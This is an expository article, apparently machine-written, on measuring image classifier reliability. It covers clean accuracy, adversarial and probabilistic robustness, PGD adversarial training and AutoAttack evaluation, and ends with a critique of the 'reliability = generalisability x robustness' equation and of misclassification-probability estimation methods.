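# Reliability as generalisation times robustness, and what adversarial training does to both

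## What generalisation, robustness and adversarial training mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks, functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights on labelled examples to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks.

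Such a classifier can fail in two ways. It may answer "cat" when shown a photograph of a dog from outside its training set. Or it may label that photograph correctly, but answer "cat" when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Success on new pictures gives little protection against altered ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of new digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack on them.

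Reliability is the probability that a classifier correctly labels an input it receives in use, including when that input has been slightly altered. It therefore accounts for failures of both generalisation and robustness.

### Accuracy on new images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, where the test images are ones its developers kept out of training. People often call this "generalisation", but the word has a second, technical use. Write $L(x,y;\theta)$ for the loss on image $x$ with true label $y$ and weights $\theta$. The expected risk is the average loss over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which images come, and the empirical risk is the average over the $n$ training images:

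$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(x,y;\theta)], \qquad R_S(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The difference $R-R_S$ is the generalisation gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call it "generalisation error" in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues say that a network generalises well when its expected risk is low, and that its gap is then small too. But a small gap does not imply low expected risk. A network that scores 99% on its training images and 90% on new ones has a gap of nine points in accuracy, yet it is a much better classifier than one that scores 70% on both and has no gap. As a factor in reliability, generalisation means accuracy on new inputs, not the gap.

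The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) takes the concept from software engineering. Clean accuracy estimates accuracy in use only if the test images are a fair sample from that profile, which is doubtful when developers have collected equal numbers of every class but some classes are more common than others in use.

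### How small is a small change

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A norm measures how far an altered copy lies from the original. For a perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to all the values, the two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_k|\delta_k|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\delta_k^2}.$$

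The first is the largest change to any single value, and the second is straight-line distance. All copies within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image form a norm ball around it, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius.

The most common radius is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets each of the 3,072 values rise or fall by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues write the same radius as $\varepsilon=8$ because they keep the original scale.

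A robustness score means little without its norm and radius, because radii vary with the dataset and can't be compared directly across norms. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested MNIST models at 0.3 and a model for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, at 4/255. Their $\ell_2$ radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, much larger numerically than the $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), but changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74.

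The definitions below make sense only if the true label is the same everywhere in the ball, which also limits how large the radius can be. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the radius exceeds 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier could be right. The usual radii seem small enough to avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues cite measurements on image datasets in which half the minimum distance between images of different classes was three to seven times the radius.

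### The worst change and the random change

An adversarial example is a point inside the ball that the classifier labels wrongly. A classifier $f$ has adversarial robustness at image $x$, with true label $y$, if there are none:

$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

This is all or nothing, since a single bad point is enough to fail. Probabilistic robustness is a matter of degree. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, lightly adapted, it is

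$$PR(x,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{\delta\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $P(\cdot\mid x)$ is a distribution of perturbations inside the ball, for instance uniform noise. If one random perturbation in ten thousand changes the label, probabilistic robustness is 0.9999 and adversarial robustness is zero.

An adversarial change to an image can affect a classifier's score much more than a random change of the same size. For example, a linear classifier might score an image by a weighted sum of its 3,072 values, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. Neural networks are not linear, but Ortiz-Jiménez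 and colleagues describe the same pattern in them. Random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks, but for virtually any image, a tiny change in some direction is enough.

Which measure matters depends on whether the input is altered by chance or by an attacker. Zhang and colleagues regard the probabilistic measure as more practical, because many applications only need the risk of a wrong answer to stay below some threshold. That seems right for sensor noise, but a low risk doesn't protect against an attacker, who will choose the one perturbation in ten thousand that causes a wrong answer.

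Over a whole test set, the worst-case definition gives robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack count as failures. Conditional robustness is the share of correctly labelled images that stay correct under attack. For a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so its conditional robustness is 44.04/87.14, or 50.5%. Clean accuracy multiplied by conditional robustness equals robust accuracy, which is the simplest case of the equation "reliability = generalisability × robustness".

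Robustness alone can be misleading, as Zhao and colleagues show with the extreme case of a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every input. No perturbation changes its output, so it is perfectly robust if robustness means only that the output stays constant, but on ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time. They use the word astuteness for robustness to the true label. Both formulas above measure robustness in this sense because they require the prediction to equal $y$, whereas verbal definitions often require only that the prediction stay the same. The classifier also scores 100% on conditional robustness, because it classifies every dog correctly under any perturbation, so only its clean accuracy of 10% reveals the problem.

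### Adversarial training, step by step

Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on unaltered examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each example. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

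The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) One update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y;\theta)\big),$$

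where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. With their CIFAR-10 settings, in levels from 0 to 255, the whole procedure runs like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
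3. Move each value by 2 levels, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project: pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255.
5. Go back to step 2 until the images have taken seven steps.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, change the weights a little to reduce it, and start again with the next batch.

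In an example of steps 1 to 4, a colour value is originally 100, so it may range from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 107. Its gradient is 0.003, which is positive, so it moves up by 2 to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. A neighbouring value is also originally 100, but its random start is 97 and its gradient is −0.2. It moves down by 2 to 95 and stays there because 95 is inside the range. The second gradient is almost seventy times the size of the first, but both values move by 2 because only the gradient's sign matters. Adversarial training runs seven of these rounds before every weight update, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

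The loss has many local peaks, so PGD might get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers therefore conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The theoretical justification for step 6 is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, because these networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

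Adversarial training can also go badly wrong. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, like the dog classifier, even though standard training could have made them accurate. Training against a weak attack fails differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$, and at large radii the networks trained on its output overfitted to that narrow set of alterations and had no resistance to PGD. With enough capacity and a strong attack, adversarial training raises robust accuracy substantially but usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

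### Why weak attacks flatter a model

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, because a better attack might have found one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

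Running PGD for more steps does not always help. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network gives the right label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's raw output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, the gradient vanished for almost every colour value. An improved PGD on cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks lowered it to about 40%.

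Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Square Attack uses random search and needs only the network's output scores, so vanishing gradients do not hinder it. The network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The variety helps when a single attack fails. On one model, FAB did not lower accuracy at all, but Square Attack cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

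They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The network of Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore gave both the AutoAttack score and the best known figure for each of more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Occasionally a mathematical proof also gives a lower limit. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's evaluation, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a formal certificate guaranteed 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

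### How official documents word it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which takes its definitions from a 2022 international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a stated period under stated conditions. This is close to the probability defined above, with the operational profile as the stated conditions, but NIST's definition adds a period of time and gives no number.

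NIST's entry on robustness is harder to reconcile with the research literature. Under the heading "Robustness or generalizability", it describes a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which combines two properties that the product equation separates. NIST does add that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. In the introduction to standard 24029-2, ISO/IEC (2023) reports that a related standard's quality model makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, which is at least consistent with treating robustness as one factor.

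NIST's 2023 definition of robustness doesn't mention a norm, a radius or an attacker, and NIST lists adversarial examples separately, under security. A supplier could therefore meet the definition with tests on photographs taken in rain and fog, without running PGD. The wording may change. NIST has announced a revision on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft terminology of adversarial machine learning, with a focus on AI agents, which is open for comment until 18 December.

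## When reliability equals accuracy times robustness

The equation "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", where DL means deep learning, comes from the conclusion of the 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. They call it a "conceptualised equation" and do not derive it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) repeat the equation in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a longer paper from largely the same group. They explain that an assessor should consider both how a model generalises to a new data point and how robust it is around that point.

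Neither paper defines the two factors exactly, and whether the equation holds depends on the definitions. It is exact if robustness means conditional robustness under a worst-case attack. If the perturbations are random, the product is slightly too low. The equation is wrong if robustness means robust accuracy, the figure benchmarks usually report.

### The probability of misclassification

Both teams actually calculate pmi, the probability of misclassification per random input:

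$$\lambda=\int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx.$$

$I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it is right, and $Op(x)$ is the density of the operational profile at $x$. Reliability is $1-\lambda$. If inputs arrive independently, $\lambda$ is the share of inputs that the classifier will get wrong in the long run. This measure adapts an older one, the probability of failure on demand, which engineers apply to systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant.

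The integral has no separate term for robustness and doesn't need one. If the profile includes altered images, the integral already counts the failures on them. A year earlier, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, wrote down essentially the same formula and called it generalisation error. They split it into a sum of three errors: one that no classifier could avoid because the true labels are themselves uncertain, one that comes from the choice of network architecture, and one that comes from imperfect training. Robustness entered only as evidence. Suppose a formal proof guarantees that the classifier's answer stays constant within some distance of each known input. If future inputs fall evenly over the input space, the error rate is at most the share of the space that these regions leave uncovered. (This works only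 if the answers at the centres are right and the true label doesn't change nearby.)

The 2021 papers bring robustness into the calculation itself by dividing the input space into small cells:

$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

$Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's failure rate inside that cell. Failures are measured against the cell's true label, so each cell must be small enough to have only one. The researchers rely on r-separation, which means that inputs of different true classes lie at least $2r$ apart, so a cell with a radius below $r$ cannot contain two classes. Estimating $Op_i$ and $\lambda_i$ for real images is a separate problem.

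Suppose three cells receive 70%, 20% and 10% of inputs and have failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Then $\lambda$ = 0.0007 + 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.0227, and reliability is 97.7%. The plain average of the three failure rates is 7.0%, about three times $\lambda$. Dong and colleagues note that the plain average equals pmi when the profile is flat, with every cell equally likely.

### When the product is exact

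To get from this sum to a product, consider an image before and after someone alters it. Let $a$ be clean accuracy, $c$ conditional robustness, and $q$ the probability that the alteration turns a wrong answer into a correct one. The probability of a correct answer on the altered image is then

$$\text{reliability}=a\,c+(1-a)\,q.$$

This holds for any classifier, because it labels every image either correctly or incorrectly at the start. It also applies to the weighted sum of cells if each cell has a test image at its centre. Then $a$ is the total weight of the cells whose centres the classifier labels correctly, $c$ is the weighted average success rate within those cells, and $q$ is the weighted average success rate within the rest.

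For worst-case perturbations, $q$ is zero because the norm ball includes the unaltered image, so a classifier that gets that image wrong has already failed. Robust accuracy is therefore exactly $ac$. The same is true of robust accuracy measured with a practical attack such as AutoAttack, as long as the evaluators count initially misclassified images as failures.

Random perturbations can correct a classifier's errors as well as cause them. A little noise may move a misclassified image that is close to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, onto the correct side. The product $ac$ is then a lower bound on reliability, because it omits the term $(1-a)q$ for these corrected errors. That term is at most the clean error rate, $1-a$, so it is small for an accurate classifier.

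One adversarially trained network in PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 83.83%. Under uniform noise with a radius of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, its correct answers stay correct 99.63% of the time, so accuracy times robustness is 83.5%. The benchmark does not report $q$, but if $q$ were 5%, the dropped term would add 0.8 points, making reliability under noise 84.3%, slightly above clean accuracy.

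Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave $q$ out by measuring probabilistic robustness only on images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered. They also corrected another team's code that had included misclassified images. They argue that a "robustly wrong" answer, one that stays wrong under perturbation, is not meaningful robustness. This is sensible for measuring robustness alone, but a full estimate of reliability should count misclassified images that noise happens to correct, because the classifier's answer in use is then correct.

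### The same fact written as a sum

The best-known decomposition in the adversarial training literature adds errors instead of multiplying successes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs, $1-a$. Boundary error is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push it across. This is $a(1-c)$ in the notation above. The two add up to $(1-a)+a(1-c)=1-ac$, which is one minus robust accuracy, so the sum and the product are equivalent. The sum is more convenient for designing a training loss, and the researchers built their TRADES method on it.

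They illustrate the conflict between the two errors with a toy problem. An input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its true label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly is right on every unaltered input. But every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker always succeeds, and its robust accuracy is 100% × 0% = 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is 50% × 100% = 50%.

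The perfect classifier does worse here because the example violates r-separation. When an attacker moves an input into the next stripe, its true label changes, but predicting the new label still counts towards robust error. The example therefore proves that the two goals can conflict in principle, but it is little evidence of a conflict on photographs, where different classes seem to lie much further apart than the usual perturbation radii.

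### Counting accuracy twice

The equation multiplies clean accuracy by conditional robustness, which is easy to confuse with robust accuracy. The PRBench network with 83.83% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 46.34% under AutoAttack, so its conditional robustness is 46.34/83.83, or 55.3%. Multiplying 83.83% by 55.3% gives back 46.34%. Multiplying 83.83% by 46.34% gives 38.8%, which isn't a meaningful probability. Robust accuracy already treats every initially misclassified image as a failure, so this calculation counts those failures twice.

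The network's robust error of 53.66% is the sum of its natural error (16.17%) and its boundary error (37.49%). The attack therefore adds more than twice as many errors as the network makes without it.

The double counting can also reverse a ranking. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on the unaltered and altered copies of an image. In the same benchmark, ALP gives higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training but much lower clean accuracy:

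| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional robustness | Clean × robust (mistaken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 55.3% | 38.8% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 65.4% | 35.8% |

Under attack, ALP's network labels two more images in every hundred correctly. The mistaken product puts it three points behind.

The mistake is understandable, because published tables mix the two kinds of score. In the same table, Zhang and colleagues average adversarial robustness over all test images but probabilistic robustness over only the images the classifier labels correctly. A reader can therefore multiply clean accuracy by the probabilistic score but not by the adversarial one. Readers can tell the two kinds apart by checking the denominator. If it includes images that the classifier got wrong from the start, the score already includes accuracy.

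### Objections to the equation

The equation holds even if accuracy and robustness are not independent, because $c$ is a conditional probability, and multiplying it by the probability of the condition is always valid. But an engineer can't raise one factor and assume that the other will stay the same. When Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a ground robot's traffic-sign detector, its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that too large a drop can harm reliability despite the gain in robustness. Both factors should therefore be estimated for the same model, using the same test images and kind of perturbation.

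Zhao and colleagues make a different, less defensible independence assumption to put a confidence bound on pmi. They treat their uncertainties about the cells' weights and failure rates as independent of one another, largely to keep the mathematics tractable, and concede that this is hard to justify in practice. The assumption affects the estimate and its error bars but not the formula for $\lambda$.

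I would be more worried about averaging, were it not for the fact that the cell formula keeps the evidence needed to correct it.

In the three-cell example, reliability is 97.7%, yet the classifier fails on one in five inputs from the rarest cell. If that cell holds pedestrians at night, the high average is not reassuring. An assessor can publish the worst cells' failure rates alongside the overall reliability, or count only the errors that matter. In Zhao and colleagues' example, labelling a red traffic light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red only hurts performance, and their method can treat the two errors separately. Neither remedy helps in regions without test images.

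Readers also can't tell from the product which factor is low. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 50% conditional robustness scores 45%, and so does one with 60% and 75%. The worst-case product assumes that someone attacks every image, so where attacks are rare, the classifier with 90% clean accuracy is far better. Reporting both clean and robust accuracy solves this problem, because readers can then calculate conditional robustness.

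### Other ways to divide reliability

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, score five properties, each from 0 to 1:

- accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data
- robustness to distribution shift, which is accuracy on data from changed conditions, such as a different hospital, divided by ordinary accuracy
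- adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under AutoAttack's four attacks divided by ordinary accuracy
- calibration, or how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- detection of unfamiliar inputs, which the model was never meant to handle

Their adversarial score is conditional robustness, so multiplying it by their accuracy score would give robust accuracy. Instead, they average all five scores, with equal weights by default, so a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. A model with no adversarial robustness could still score 0.8. The classifier that always answers "dogs" has 10% accuracy and 100% robustness, which average to 55% but multiply to 10%.

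Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs cover things that the product leaves out. They matter when a system can hand a doubtful case to a person, whereas pmi assumes that someone acts on every answer. If the operational profile is right, pmi already includes distribution shift, which needs its own score mainly because test images often come from the wrong profile. Multiplying accuracy by both robustness scores would not give accuracy on shifted images under attack, because Corso and colleagues attacked only unshifted images.

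Researchers funded by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, evaluated more than 500 models on animal photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. For most pairs of properties, one score accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other, and accuracy had only a weak negative correlation with adversarial robustness. This weak correlation is poor evidence against a trade-off, because the researchers first subtracted the average of each family of training methods, which removes the effect of choosing adversarial training. On the animal photographs, adversarial training always reduced ordinary accuracy. CSET concluded that regulators should not treat reliability as a single, easily measured property, and should decide which aspects of it matter for each use.

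A 2026 decomposition concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (how much harm its failures do). They leave accuracy out, arguing that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. Their robustness score is

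$$\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under perturbation}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\,1\right),$$

where the perturbations are everyday ones, such as reworded instructions or a tool that times out, and not attacks. Without the cap, this ratio equals $c+(1-a)q/a$. It therefore includes the lucky corrections that conditional robustness omits, and multiplying it by ordinary accuracy gives accuracy under perturbation exactly. The cap matters only when perturbations help more than they harm, as in the PRBench example with $q$ at 5%, where the ratio would be 1.006.

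The score leaves out accuracy, so an agent that completes 10% of its tasks under all conditions is perfectly robust, like the "dogs" classifier. Multiplying the score by accuracy gives the chance of a correct result. Rabanser and colleagues average the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability but keep safety separate, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good in an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the four dimensions to classifiers, and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

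Other recent work rates individual predictions instead of whole models. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) treats the two as complementary aspects of a prediction's reliability. In the comparison in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a local measure of robustness performed best in most of the standard cases. *Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) splits a classifier into a reliability estimate for each input and a predictable component. On simulated data with two classes, the combined model was 62% accurate, compared with 61% for an ordinary network, and accuracy rose when the researchers kept only the inputs with higher estimated reliability. Such an estimate is useful if the system may decline to answer, but it doesn't replace pmi, which must also include the difficult inputs.

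## How to estimate the reliability of a trained classifier

The most direct way to estimate pmi is to draw inputs at random from the operational profile, have people label them, and count the classifier's errors. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the share of errors estimates the failure probability and that a binomial confidence interval gives the uncertainty. This works if the draws are independent, the labels are right and the system doesn't change. It also takes a lot of labelling, because to show with 95% confidence that pmi is below 0.01%, an assessor needs about 30,000 labelled inputs, and the classifier must make no errors on them.

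The 2021 procedure of Zhao and colleagues tests the classifier on many inputs with each label. The assessor takes a labelled input, generates altered copies close enough to share its label, and weights the classifier's failures on those copies by how often such inputs occur in use.

### The procedure

1. Find the smallest distance between known inputs of different classes. Divide the input space into cells smaller than that, so that each cell should contain only one class.
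2. Estimate how often inputs in use will fall in each cell. The researchers use kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump of probability on every data point and adds up the bumps. The density at a cell's centre times the cell's volume gives $Op_i$. This step needs no labels.
3. Label each cell. A cell that contains labelled data takes their label. In an empty cell, the classifier labels some random points and the majority wins. If a cell turns out to contain two classes, the assessor assumes that the classifier always fails there.
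4. Draw random points from each labelled cell, every point being equally likely, and record the share that the classifier gets wrong. This is $\lambda_i$.
5. Combine the cells into a mean and an upper confidence bound.

Step 5 needs a variance for each estimate as well as a mean. For $\lambda_i$ it follows from the number of points: 10 errors in 1,000 give a failure rate of 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. For $Op_i$, the researchers refit the density on resampled copies of the data and see how much it moves. Write $p_i$ and $s_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of the estimate of $Op_i$, and $f_i$ and $t_i$ for those of the estimate of $\lambda_i$. If all these estimates are independent, the estimate of pmi has mean $m$ and variance $v$, where

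$$m=\sum_i p_i f_i, \qquad v=\sum_i\big(f_i^2 s_i^2+p_i^2 t_i^2+s_i^2 t_i^2\big).$$

The upper bound is $m+z\sqrt{v}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

### An example in two dimensions

The researchers' main example comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge. Each input is a point in a unit square, and the classifier must sort the points into two classes. The researchers estimated $r$ as the smallest distance between known points of different classes, which was 0.004013. They divided the square into square cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They also tried two synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense.

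| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted mean cell failure rate | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse synthetic | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense synthetic | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

The unweighted mean is the lowest of the three figures because it counts every cell equally, including large areas where the classifier rarely fails. In the Siemens data, most failures occur near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square. Inputs are also most common there, so weighting by the operational profile raises the estimate from 0.002982 to 0.004891. In the sparse dataset, the profile is nearly flat, so the weights make little difference.

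It is harder to explain why the test error, 0.0180, is nearly four times the pmi of 0.004891. Zhao and colleagues point out that these classifiers are very robust and that their method relies mainly on robustness evidence. But if the test points are a fair sample from the profile, the test error is itself an unbiased estimate of pmi.

The most likely cause is the labelling of empty cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote gives the cell that wrong label, so its estimated failure rate is zero. The other datasets fit this explanation. The test error is almost ten times pmi with sparse data, which presumably leaves more cells empty, but only 1.5 times pmi with dense data. The density estimate may also contribute, because its bumps have a width setting of 0.2, or 50 cells, which would blur any narrow concentration of inputs around the boundary.

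The 97.5% upper bound for the Siemens example is 0.004899, barely above the mean. It allows for random error in steps 2 and 4 but not for mislabelled cells, so it offers little reassurance when the test error is 0.0180. (The published variance of 0.000004 gives this bound only if it is really a standard deviation. Taken as a variance, it would put the bound at 0.0088.)

### What changes for images

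A space of images has too many cells to check each one. Dividing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values into just two ranges would produce $2^{3072}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress the images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one reduces an image to a few numbers and the other reconstructs the image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. Images with similar features lie close together in the space of these numbers, called the latent space.

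The researchers estimate the operational profile and define the cells in the latent space, but they still measure robustness on pixels, since compression would remove most small perturbations. For each latent cell, they take many sample images, perturb the pixels of each one, and average the failure rates. They do this only for the most frequently visited cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 0.43 seconds per MNIST cell and 6.74 seconds per CIFAR-10 cell, this takes about 20 and 43 hours if the cells are processed one after another.

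The estimate also has to assume a failure rate for the untested cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing cells that cover, say, 99% of the profile and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. If the tested cells have an average failure rate of 3.65%, this raises the estimate to 0.99 × 3.65% + 1% ≈ 4.6%.

Random sampling is also too slow when failures are rare. To see even one failure that occurs once in a million perturbations, an assessor needs about a million samples. Multilevel splitting reaches such failures in stages:

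1. Generate perturbed copies of an image at random, and score each by how close the classifier comes to a wrong answer.
2. Keep the tenth of the copies that come closest.
3. Make new copies by small random moves from those, rejecting any move that falls back below the cut-off score.
4. Repeat until the copies are misclassified.

Each stage multiplies the probability by 0.1, so a failure that takes six stages to reach has a probability of about one in a million. Estimating that probability with 1,000 copies per stage takes roughly 6,000 copies.

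For normally trained networks, the 2021 results were as follows:

| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted mean failure rate | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

Here pmi is higher than the test error because noise causes many failures that a test on unaltered images misses. In the two-dimensional example, pmi was lower than the test error. The CIFAR-10 network labels 91.5% of test images correctly, but its estimated reliability is 76.6%. If noise rarely corrects a wrong answer, the network's conditional robustness is about 84%. The profile matters more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because the MNIST network is more robust on common kinds of digit than on rare ones. Zhao and colleagues give no variance or confidence bound for either dataset.

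Dong and colleagues changed the last step. They centre a norm ball on the reconstruction of each data point, draw $k$ of the balls at random, and calculate

$$m=\frac{w_1 f_1+\dots+w_k f_k}{w_1+\dots+w_k},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated density of the profile at ball $i$ and $f_i$ is the estimated failure rate inside it. This version does have a confidence bound, which comes from the spread of failure rates among the sampled balls. But the weights look like a mistake if the data are a fair sample from the profile. Common kinds of input then already supply more of the balls, and weighting by density counts their frequency a second time. A plain average over the balls would be the natural estimate. Density weights are right for cells of equal size, as in the two-dimensional example.

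### Assumptions that can fail

**The estimate assumes that the data represent operational use.** Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of cars and 10% of cyclists. A dataset with equal numbers of each gives a pmi of 5.5%, but on a road with 95% cars and 5% cyclists it is 1.45%. An assessor can detect such a mismatch by comparing the data with operational logs on features such as time of day or location. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data, adding simulated inputs, or re-estimating the operational profile while the system is in use, with an alarm for sudden changes. When operational data are scarce, the assessor has to rely more on other evidence. For autonomous-vehicle software, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists independent tests, robustness analyses and experience with comparable systems as grounds for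 an assessor's prior beliefs about a classifier.

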